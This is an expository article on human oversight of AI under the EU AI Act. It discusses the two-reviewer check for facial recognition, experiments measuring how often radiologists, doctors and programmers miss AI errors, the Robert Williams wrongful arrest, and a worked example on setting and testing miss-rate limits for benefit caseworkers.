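The two-person check in Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, which the European Commission's *Recital 17* describes as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Suppose a stadium scans the faces of arriving fans to find those it has banned. Under the European Commission's text of that paragraph, the stadium may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" the identification.

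The two-person check does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police are not exempt automatically, but a country could exempt them even though their mistakes can put people in jail.

Here, a miss is a false match that a reviewer confirms, and the pair misses only if both reviewers confirm it. (Psychologists who study face matching use "miss" for the opposite error, overlooking a true match.) The rule doesn't limit how often the pair may miss. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* gives the serious consequences of an incorrect match as the reason for the extra check, but it also makes compliance easy. Both reviewers may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. Article 12, as reproduced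 on ai-act-law.eu, requires the logs to identify the people who took part. Two names in a log may not prove that both people checked, just as the two signatures at the chemical plant didn't prove it when only one worker had checked.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two equally good reviewers each confirm a share p of false matches, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both confirm is

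p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose that the stadium compares 50,000 fans with 1,000 banned people, and that one comparison in a million produces a false match. That is 50 million comparisons and 50 false matches. If each reviewer confirms 20 per cent of them, the results are:

| Correlation between reviewers' errors | False matches both confirm | Innocent fans turned away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 2 |
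| 0.25 | 8% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 |
| 1 (always the same) | 20% | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer confirms 60 per cent of the false matches that the first confirmed. A regulator who assumed the two reviewers' errors were independent would underestimate the harm by a factor of three.

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some false matches are much harder to spot than others. Suppose that a fifth of false matches involve a blurred image or a close lookalike, and that each reviewer confirms 80 per cent of these but only 5 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer then confirms 20 per cent of all false matches, and both confirm 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 13 per cent. Putting the reviewers in separate rooms wouldn't lower that figure, but a better camera might.

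Other causes are easier to remove. If both reviewers see the AI's similarity score, or anything else on the screen, it may push them in the same direction. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 members of the public to compare a criminal's photograph with three faces that software had supposedly found. All three people were presumably innocent, but 74 per cent of participants picked one of them in one task and 57 per cent in the other.

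In the first task, the researchers gave the faces random scores. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar, but the scores didn't affect whom they picked. In the second task, the researchers randomly attached personal details to the faces. Of the participants who picked someone, 51 per cent chose the man who supposedly had a record of similar crimes, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The participants had no training and most failed an attention check, so the size of these effects may not carry over to professionals. But Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier study in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches, and professional examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top.

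The strongest cause of correlation between the two reviewers is probably the second knowing the first's answer. A second reviewer who always agrees with the first has a correlation of 1 and adds nothing. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that a second person check each judgement without knowing what the first decided. They also suggest shuffling the candidates and hiding the scores, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

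### How well people compare faces

The 20 per cent in the table is realistic for untrained people working with good photographs. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 volunteers pairs of passport-style photographs. Each volunteer judged three pairs showing the same person and nine false matches, which were pairs of different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as similar. The false matches were grouped into three bands by how strict a threshold they would have passed. Volunteers judged 8.5 per cent of the false matches in the least strict band to be the same person, and 21 per cent in the strictest. This error rate also varied nearly twofold depending on which of four comparably accurate algorithms had produced the matches.

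A stricter threshold therefore raises the reviewers' miss rate, because the false matches that get past it are the closest lookalikes. But it is still much safer. If it lets through a hundredth as many false matches, then even if reviewers wrongly confirm two and a half times the share of them, only about a fortieth as many innocent people are affected. A regulator who limited only the miss rate could push the stadium towards the looser threshold.

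The volunteers did not see the algorithm's decisions, and three-quarters of their pairs showed different people, which may have made them more likely to reject a match. Real reviewers often have worse images and know that the software has already found a match. But the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band, and they expect trained examiners to do better.

Volunteers also confirmed only 67 per cent of the true matches. This matters for a rule that requires two confirmations, because the second reviewer can reject true matches as well as false ones. For the strictest band, the formula gives:

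| | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 67% | 21% | 1.25 |
| Two, independent | 45% | 4% | 1.58 |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 56% | 13% | 1.29 |

If the correlation is 0.5, two reviewers are hardly better than one at telling true matches from false ones. The stadium could get almost the same result by telling a single reviewer to be more cautious. Independent reviewers are better at telling the matches apart, but they would let in more than half of the banned fans whom the system had correctly identified.

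Comparing one pair of faces is also easier than searching a list of candidates, and many police and passport systems present their results as lists. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the lists that Australian passport officers use to detect fraud. Software searched more than a million passport images for the faces most similar to an applicant's photograph. Participants saw eight faces for up to 18 seconds and had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there. Half of the lists included the applicant, usually in a photograph several years old.

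| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent. The passport officers averaged eight years in the job, but neither they nor the examiners did better with more years of service. Individual staff scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. The examiners overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else but were less likely to pick the wrong person, which is the error that Article 14(5) is meant to prevent. Seven people are too few to establish how good examiners are in general, and the study can't show whether training or natural ability made the difference.

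The task was hard, partly because the faces had aged. But passport officers also struggled to match a photograph to a live person. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found that officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed somebody else.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment in which Australian government face examiners worked with lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With longer lists, they found fewer true matches and picked more wrong people. The increase in wrong picks is to be expected, because each extra candidate is another chance to make a mistake. If an examiner has only a 1 per cent chance of mistaking any one stranger for the suspect, the chance of at least one mistake among 150 strangers is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78 per cent.

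These results make "competence" and "training" doubtful substitutes for accuracy. An employer could select better reviewers, but the gain may be modest. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018), Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues gave 114 students standard face tests and, a week later, a version of the passport task with four candidates. Students who had scored well above average on the standard tests got 78 per cent right on the passport task, compared with 70.5 per cent for the whole group. The best predictor of a student's score was their earlier score on the same task with different faces.

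Averaging the ratings of three unselected students helped more. The probability of rating a true match above a false one, where 50 per cent is guessing, rose from 87 to 94 per cent. Because the students all rated the same images, this gain already accounts for errors caused by difficult faces, but not for the effect of reviewers knowing each other's answers. Averaging also uses each person's confidence, which two separate clicks on "confirm" would not record.

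### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 five expensive watches disappeared from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The following March, the city's police sent three images of the suspect to the Michigan State Police for a facial recognition search. *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (American Civil Liberties Union, 2024) contains the sworn account of the examiner who ran the search. The ACLU, a civil rights organisation, helped to represent Williams when he later sued the city.

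Two algorithms each returned 243 faces, and a search of an FBI database returned none. Williams, who was innocent, appeared ninth on one list, in a driver's licence photograph, and wasn't on the other. The examiner knew this but didn't act on it, and no protocol required her to check whether the algorithm had also matched other photographs of him. The FBI and a private company had trained her in facial comparison. She compared his nose, lips, ears, cheeks and facial hair with the suspect's and found enough similarities to report him as an investigative lead. She didn't check whether the licence was current. A similarity score appeared directly below each photograph, but she testified that she didn't look at the scores.

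She then emailed her report for peer review to her supervisor's supervisor, who agreed with it. The second reviewer did not receive the lists or the examiner's notes, so she could judge whether Williams looked like the suspect, but not whether another candidate looked more like the suspect. She also already knew the first reviewer's answer.

Next, the police showed a witness Williams's photograph alongside five others, and the witness picked him. The police applied for a warrant based only on the software's lead and this identification, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in a later Detroit case. The brief quotes a psychologist who gave expert evidence for Williams. She pointed out that software had chosen him from millions of photographs because he resembled the suspect, whereas a detective had chosen the other five from saved pictures.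 The witness was therefore likely to repeat the software's mistake.

Williams spent 30 hours in custody before his release on bail, and a prosecutor later dropped the charges (WITF's *The computer got it wrong* (2020)). PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* reports that the prosecutor's office apologised and said the police investigation hadn't justified the case.

The examiner testified that her comparison was meant only to produce a candidate for the police to look into, not to identify anyone. The detectives therefore share responsibility for the failure. Still, two state employees had agreed on the wrong man. A European court might well find that their checks weren't "separate", but a log with two names in it wouldn't have revealed that.

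Detroit has since banned arrests based only on a facial recognition lead and a line-up, and requires independent evidence. This is probably a better safeguard than another look at the same face, because a suspect's alibi doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a suit against a detective who allegedly relied on a match alone. The man he arrested had shown he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the disputed cheque (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)).

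### Measuring the pair

The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on remote biometric identification. DIN's table of contents for the draft includes the headings "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" and "Manual reviewer competency requirements", and another on technically preventing the use of unreviewed identifications. The headings don't show whether independence means hiding the first reviewer's answer or only giving each reviewer a separate login. They also don't show whether a reviewer proves competence with a test score or a certificate of attendance.

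A performance version of the rule would limit the share of false matches that both reviewers confirm. To measure that share, the stadium could plant pairs of photographs of different people whom its own algorithm scores above its threshold, since random strangers would be too easy to tell apart. It would also plant true matches to count how many the reviewers reject. The stadium would know the correct answers from the start, which makes this simpler than testing oversight of benefit decisions.

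The test should record each reviewer's answer separately. If each confirms 20 of 100 planted false matches and both confirm the same 12, the formula gives a correlation of 0.5, and the stadium needs to look for a shared cause. The stadium would need about 75 planted false matches with no joint errors to show that the pair confirms fewer than 4 per cent.

It would need that many for each demographic group, because an average can hide a high miss rate for a minority. Britain's police inspectorate found in November 2026 that the algorithm used for searches of stored images was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities (Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026)). Reviewers can add to this disparity. If the software wrongly flags members of one group three times as often as members of another, and the pair confirms twice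 as large a share of those errors, an innocent member of the first group is six times as likely to be turned away. Equal miss rates would still leave a threefold difference, so a regulator should also compare wrongly confirmed matches per 100,000 people scanned in each group.

It is hard to predict which ethnic groups reviewers will judge less accurately. People generally find it harder to match faces of another ethnicity, and two reviewers from the same background might share that weakness. But in the 2015 passport study, White and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy for non-Caucasian applicants, 52 per cent against 48. They suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for Caucasian applicants because it had more Caucasian faces to search. The result could therefore differ with another database, so each deployer would have to test with its own.

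## Experiments on people who check AI output

In experiments where researchers know which of an AI system's outputs are wrong, the people checking them usually leave between a third and four-fifths of the errors uncorrected. Most participants were professionals doing a version of their ordinary work, such as reading mammograms or answering medical questions. None were benefits officers, but these figures are still a better guide to an officer's miss rate than the 0.1 that process engineers assume for an operator responding to an alarm.

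### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the details. The 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, they saw a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

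| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group chose a wrong category in more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong. Every group also chose a wrong category in about a fifth of the cases where the advice was right. A wrong category doesn't always change what happens to the patient. The researchers made up the suggestions, so no AI was involved.

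Newer studies use real AI systems. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The 60 mammograms included 14 in which the AI had overlooked a cancer and 14 in which it had flagged something harmless. Hall (2026) reports the results in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Readers found 71 per cent of the overlooked cancers without the AI and 39 per cent with it. They also looked at fewer points per second with the AI, but the change from 0.47 to 0.44 seems too small to explain the whole drop.

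Of the mammograms the AI wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with AI and 21 per cent without it. Hall treats this as good judgement, but the readers using AI still failed to correct 61 per cent of the false flags, the same share as for the overlooked cancers.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a lower figure from a study by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan. The team changed 30 per cent of an AI's categories by one step without telling the six radiologists taking part. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it 36 per cent of the time. That figure may understate their misses, since it doesn't count wrong answers that differed from the AI's.

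AI can still make radiologists better on balance. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found more cancers. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a study published a week after Taib's found that AI brought general radiologists' detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. But regulators of human oversight also need to know what happens when the AI is wrong.

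### Doctors and programmers checking language models

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that a language model made without tampering. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw the model's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

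In 48 cases the doctor began with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. The doctors kept the right answer in 65 per cent of these. That suggests a miss rate of 35 per cent, but it leaves out the cases in which the doctor and the model were both wrong from the start. The study's counts imply this full table:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
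| Model wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Model right | 577 | 67 | 644 |

If a miss is any wrong final answer to a question the model also got wrong, the doctors' miss rate is 61 out of 92, or 66 per cent. Their false alarm rate is 67 out of 644, or 10 per cent. The invented benefits officer does much better than these doctors on both measures, with a miss rate of 40 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent.

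The doctors did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone. If they had accepted all of its answers, 92 would have been wrong instead of 128. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes other trials in which doctors using GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. Before setting a limit on misses, a regulator should check that the overseer prevents more errors than they add.

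Another trial planted the errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent for the others. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, the misled group's accuracy on the three altered cases was

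2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7 per cent

This implies a miss rate of about 38 per cent. Only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The miss rate would probably have been higher if all of them had read the advice.

Programmers did no better than the skin doctors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use an AI coding agent to write six short functions. The agent got two right, made two errors that the automatic checks caught, and made two silent errors that passed the checks. In one silent error, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants left 43 of 71 silent errors unfixed, a miss rate of 61 per cent. The researchers traced how each miss happened:

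| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, the participant had done some checking of their own, so only the other six would have violated a rule that officers must "actively review" each recommendation.

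### Errors that people would have made anyway

Cases that an AI gets wrong can also be hard for its overseer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of these (2.3 per cent), and the researchers hadn't planted the errors. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120, so their miss rate was 78 per cent.

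In at least 81 of those cases, though, the pathologists had also been wrong without the AI, and in only 12 did the AI turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. A provider could truthfully report that its AI misled pathologists in 10 per cent of the cases it got wrong, even though they failed to correct 78 per cent of its errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another study of pathologists, puts automation bias at about 7 per cent of cases, again counting only errors that probably wouldn't have happened without the AI. The 78 per cent figure is the relevant one for a limit based on harm to patients. The 10 per cent figure is more useful to a designer, because telling pathologists to trust the AI less won't help with diagnoses they can't make themselves.

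The table brings the measurements together. A dash means that the comparison isn't available.

| People | AI outputs that were wrong | Errors left standing | Wrong on the same cases without AI | Wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch's 27 radiologists | 30% | 55–80% | – | 18–20% |
| Taib's 10 readers, overlooked cancers | 47% in all | 61% | 29% | – |
| Taib's 10 readers, false flags | 47% in all | 61% | 79% | – |
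| Pesapane's 6 radiologists | 30% | 36% | – | – |
| 22 misled doctors in Pakistan | 50% | about 38% | – | about 10% (other group) |
| 46 skin doctors | 12.5% | 66% | 48% | 10% |
| Lung pathologists | 2.3% | 78% | at least 68% | – |
| 36 programmers | 67%, half of them silent | 61% of silent errors | – | – |

None of these groups comes close to the 10 per cent limit worked out for the benefits office.

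### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

Discrimination is harder to count than wrong diagnoses, because the rejection of one woman does not prove discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for a pattern across many choices made by 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

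The researchers had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The better the chosen person had performed, the more the professional could earn. About a third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

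The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The experiment is strong evidence that oversight didn't remove the AI's bias, but it doesn't provide a miss rate because no individual recommendation counted as wrong.

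The professionals often overrode the AI, so blind obedience can't explain the result. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* concludes that people tended to override the fair AI to suit their own preferences and to follow the generic AI when it agreed with them.

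Overriding the AI so often didn't improve the lenders' choices either. Lenders with the generic AI picked people who repaid about 110 points on average, no better than the researchers would expect from picking at random. The people the AI recommended repaid 120. The AI's advantage may be inflated because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the AI on.

### Override rates and review times

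Teams with the same override rate can have very different miss rates. Suppose that two teams of benefits officers each review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each overturns 60:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 45 | 15 |
| Sound recommendations overturned | 15 | 45 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 70% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 80 |

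Team A removes most of the AI's errors, but team B leaves more wrong decisions than the 50 the AI would have made alone. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because team B could meet a higher target by overturning more claims at random.

The two teams could have the same average review time too. Team A would average four minutes if it spent two minutes on each of 900 routine claims and 22 minutes on each of 100 doubtful ones. Team B would average the same if it spent four minutes on every claim. A very short review time is still a warning, because nobody can read a long file in ten seconds, but a longer time shows only that the file was open.

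Activity logs can even be misleading. The programmers who fixed a silent error spent 62 per cent of their time on the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it. A manager who ranked staff by keystrokes might therefore reward the people who missed the error. Asking the programmers how confident they were wouldn't have helped much either, because in 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

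### What reduced misses

Explanations of AI output have had mixed results. In Milan, the share of altered advice that radiologists followed fell from 36 to 18 per cent when heatmaps showed them which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may have helped. The heatmaps may also have revealed which categories had been altered, if they still reflected the AI's original assessment. When an AI makes a genuine error, its explanation is more likely to agree with the error.

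*AI Consilium* describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which a biased AI made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, likewise reports that people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor advice, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of using it.

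Some explanations may make errors more convincing. When the skin doctors thought that a cited source supported the model's wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when they saw no such support. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so part of the gap may be due to some wrong answers being more plausible to begin with. Still, a benefits office should be wary of an AI that attaches a rule to every recommendation unless the officer has time to check that the rule applies.

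*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that displayed a computer-using agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and felt more confident in their answers, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

General warnings did little. The warning about discrimination didn't make the hiring and banking professionals any less likely to follow the generic AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Seeing the AI fail may work better, but not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the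 result as suggestive.

Many proposals for better oversight would have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In Milan this made almost no difference. The radiologists changed a correct first reading to match the altered advice in 34 per cent of cases, against 36 per cent when they saw the advice first. The skin doctors all answered first and still ended up wrong on two-thirds of the questions that the model got wrong. Recording the first answer is still useful because an office can then tell which misses the AI caused.

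The evidence that more time helps people catch errors is fairly weak. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a silent error and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but they may have spent the extra minutes fixing the error after they found it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, automation bias was no more frequent under time pressure, though the pressure may have made it more severe. The study had few cases of the bias, so it could easily have missed an effect on frequency.

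The doctors in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, but it did not protect them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Knowledge of the subject looks more useful. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent errors and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear from 63 to 23 per cent, but very experienced readers still rated 63 per cent as clear. A benefits office would probably gain more from choosing checkers who know the benefit rules well than from running a course on automation bias.

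Feedback is the most promising remedy in these studies. After the programmers saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They checked no more often, but they were better at recognising the errors their checks exposed. Every participant got the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement, and one participant said they had suspected a trap. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, which an office that planted errors would already have.

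Accountability could make people check AI output more carefully or less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. An officer who expects a manager to examine wrong approvals has a reason to look harder. But if the office requires a written justification for every override and none for an approval, approving becomes the safe choice for the officer. An office would do better to examine a sample of both approvals and overrides.

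### How far the figures apply elsewhere

In most of these experiments, AI errors were far more common than an office would tolerate in practice. People, including airport screeners, miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so real miss rates could be higher. The lung pathologists' miss rate of 78 per cent, at an error rate of 2.3 per cent, fits that pattern, but their cases may have been harder. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane's team regard their study as a demonstration that wrong advice sways radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does so in real screening.

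The participants were also volunteers in short sessions, and their mistakes harmed nobody. One programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. Officers deciding real claims might take more care, or less after a year in which the AI was nearly always right. The samples are small as well. With 43 misses out of 71, the programmers' true miss rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 71 per cent. Results varied even more between tasks, with participants fixing 8 per cent of the silent errors in one and 75 per cent in another.

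The skin doctors checked output from Llama 4 Scout and the doctors in Pakistan used GPT-4o, and much stronger models have since appeared. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

Suppose that 400 of the benefits system's 600 yearly errors are obvious and 200 are subtle, and that the officer catches 85 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. The officer catches 360 errors, a miss rate of 40 per cent. An update then removes 350 of the obvious errors. The officer, still catching the same share of each kind, now catches about 62 of the remaining 250, and the miss rate rises to 75 per cent. Claimants are better off, because the number of wrong decisions that get through falls from 240 to about 188, but a regulator who looked only at the miss rate would conclude that oversight had become much worse.

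## A worked example: deriving and testing a limit for benefit decisions

Suppose that a national agency uses AI to recommend which benefit claims to refuse, and that one of its ten caseworkers must confirm each refusal before it takes effect. The agency is larger than the benefits office in the earlier examples, and its figures are also invented. Each year the AI recommends 20,000 refusals, of which 18,000 are sound and 2,000 are wrong. A miss is a wrong refusal that a caseworker confirms. If the regulator tolerates at most 200 of these a year, the highest tolerable miss rate is

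200 ÷ 2,000 = 10 per cent

The agency can estimate the yearly total of wrong recommendations, here 2,000, by having experts re-examine a random sample of all recommendations. If they found 100 wrong ones among 1,000, the yearly total could be from about 1,650 to 2,400. The limit would be about 12 per cent at the lowest total and 8 per cent at the highest, so a cautious regulator would use 8 per cent. The rest of this example assumes the total is exactly 2,000.

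### Three ways to justify 200

The regulator could require that the new process wrongly refuse no more people than the old one. If staff working without AI wrongly refused 200 claimants a year, caseworkers could miss at most 200 of the AI's 2,000 wrongful recommendations to refuse, a limit of 10 per cent. But real agencies can do much worse. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9 and 19 per cent of American unemployment benefit denials over ten years were improper. At those rates, an agency that refused about 18,200 claims a year would have made between 1,600 and 3,500 wrongful refusals. At the upper end, caseworkers could confirm all 2,000 of the AI's wrongful recommendations and still do better than before.

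The American figures also include mistakes that a caseworker couldn't have found in the file, such as wages an employer misreported, because federal reviewers interview people again and collect new evidence. A regulator therefore has to decide whether a refusal counts as wrong whenever it contradicts the facts or only when it contradicts the file. It is fair to hold caseworkers responsible only for what they could have found out.

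A calculation of costs gives a different kind of answer. Suppose that a minute of a caseworker's time costs €1, and that every extra five minutes per case halves the misses:

| Minutes per case | Miss rate | Wrongful refusals a year | Extra cost per refusal prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 800 | – |
| 10 | 20% | 400 | €250 |
| 15 | 10% | 200 | €500 |
| 20 | 5% | 100 | €1,000 |
| 25 | 2.5% | 50 | €2,000 |

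Stopping at 200 makes sense if a wrongful refusal does between €500 and €1,000 of harm. That seems low for a family that can't pay its rent. At €1,500 the agency should spend 20 minutes on each case, and the limit falls to 5 per cent. The weak point is the assumption that longer reviews reduce misses. Experiments on people checking AI output provide little evidence for it, so a real agency would have to measure the effect.

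A panel could also set the limit, much as American radiologists did for mammograms, but its choice may depend on who the members are. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked people in the United States and Britain to choose between a public servant and a faster AI that wrongly rejected more claims. On average, American participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved, and British participants would accept 5 points more. Benefit claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) confirmed claimants' reluctance in a larger sample of 3,249 people.

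These surveys can't supply the limit directly. If 5 points means five more wrongful refusals per 100 claims, then each week saved would allow 1,000 more wrongful refusals a year among 20,000 claims. British participants also slightly preferred the public servant when the AI was equally fast and accurate, so their answers reflect a dislike of AI as well as a tolerance for error. But the surveys are a good reason to put claimants on the panel instead of asking officials to guess what claimants would accept.

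The three methods could produce these limits, among others:

| Basis | Assumption | Wrongful refusals tolerated | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | Staff wrongly refused 200 people a year | 200 | 10% |
| Old process | 9% of 18,200 refusals were wrong | 1,638 | 82% |
| Costs | A wrongful refusal does €750 of harm | 200 | 10% |
| Costs | A wrongful refusal does €1,500 of harm | 100 | 5% |
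| Panel | Officials choose | 200 | 10% |
| Panel | Half the members are claimants | 120 | 6% |

A regulator could reasonably treat the old process's miss rate as a ceiling and set a lower limit if the costs or the panel support one. It should set the limit before anyone tests the caseworkers, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one they can meet.

### A limit on wrong reversals

Suppose the regulator lets caseworkers overturn at most 5 per cent of sound refusals, to keep them from overturning everything. That allows 900 wrong reversals a year, each of which pays someone who isn't entitled to the money. A team exactly at both limits would correctly overturn 1,800 refusals and wrongly overturn 900, so a third of its reversals would be mistakes.

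Meeting both limits takes a discrimination (d′) of about 2.9. An officer with a d′ of 2.3, like the one in the first example, would wrongly overturn about 2,750 sound refusals if they missed only 10 per cent of errors. In the same bell-curve model, a team that just met both limits would be using the best threshold if a wrongful refusal were about five times as bad as a wrong reversal. The regulator should check that it agrees with that ratio.

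American disability benefits offer a real benchmark. State agencies make the initial decisions for the federal Social Security Administration (SSA), and SSA's *Performance accuracy standard* gives a target of 99 per cent correct decisions. That would allow 200 wrong decisions in 20,000 cases, counting both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The two limits above together allow 1,100, an accuracy of only 94.5 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the AI alone.

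Limiting only one kind of error can make another kind worse. In SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food, the payment error rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of the benefits paid. The federal department in charge put the national rate at 10.62 per cent for 2025 (USDA 2026). States at or above 6 per cent will have to pay between 5 and 15 per cent of benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) point out in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* that wrongful denials don't count towards the rate and carry no comparable penalty. They oppose the law that imposes these costs on states, and report that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits.

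### How many errors to plant

Manufacturers use acceptance sampling to decide whether a batch of parts is good enough without inspecting every part. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that a plan consists of a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the most defects the sample can contain for the batch to pass. The agency can treat its caseworkers' decisions as the batch and their misses as the defects, and create the sample by planting known errors.

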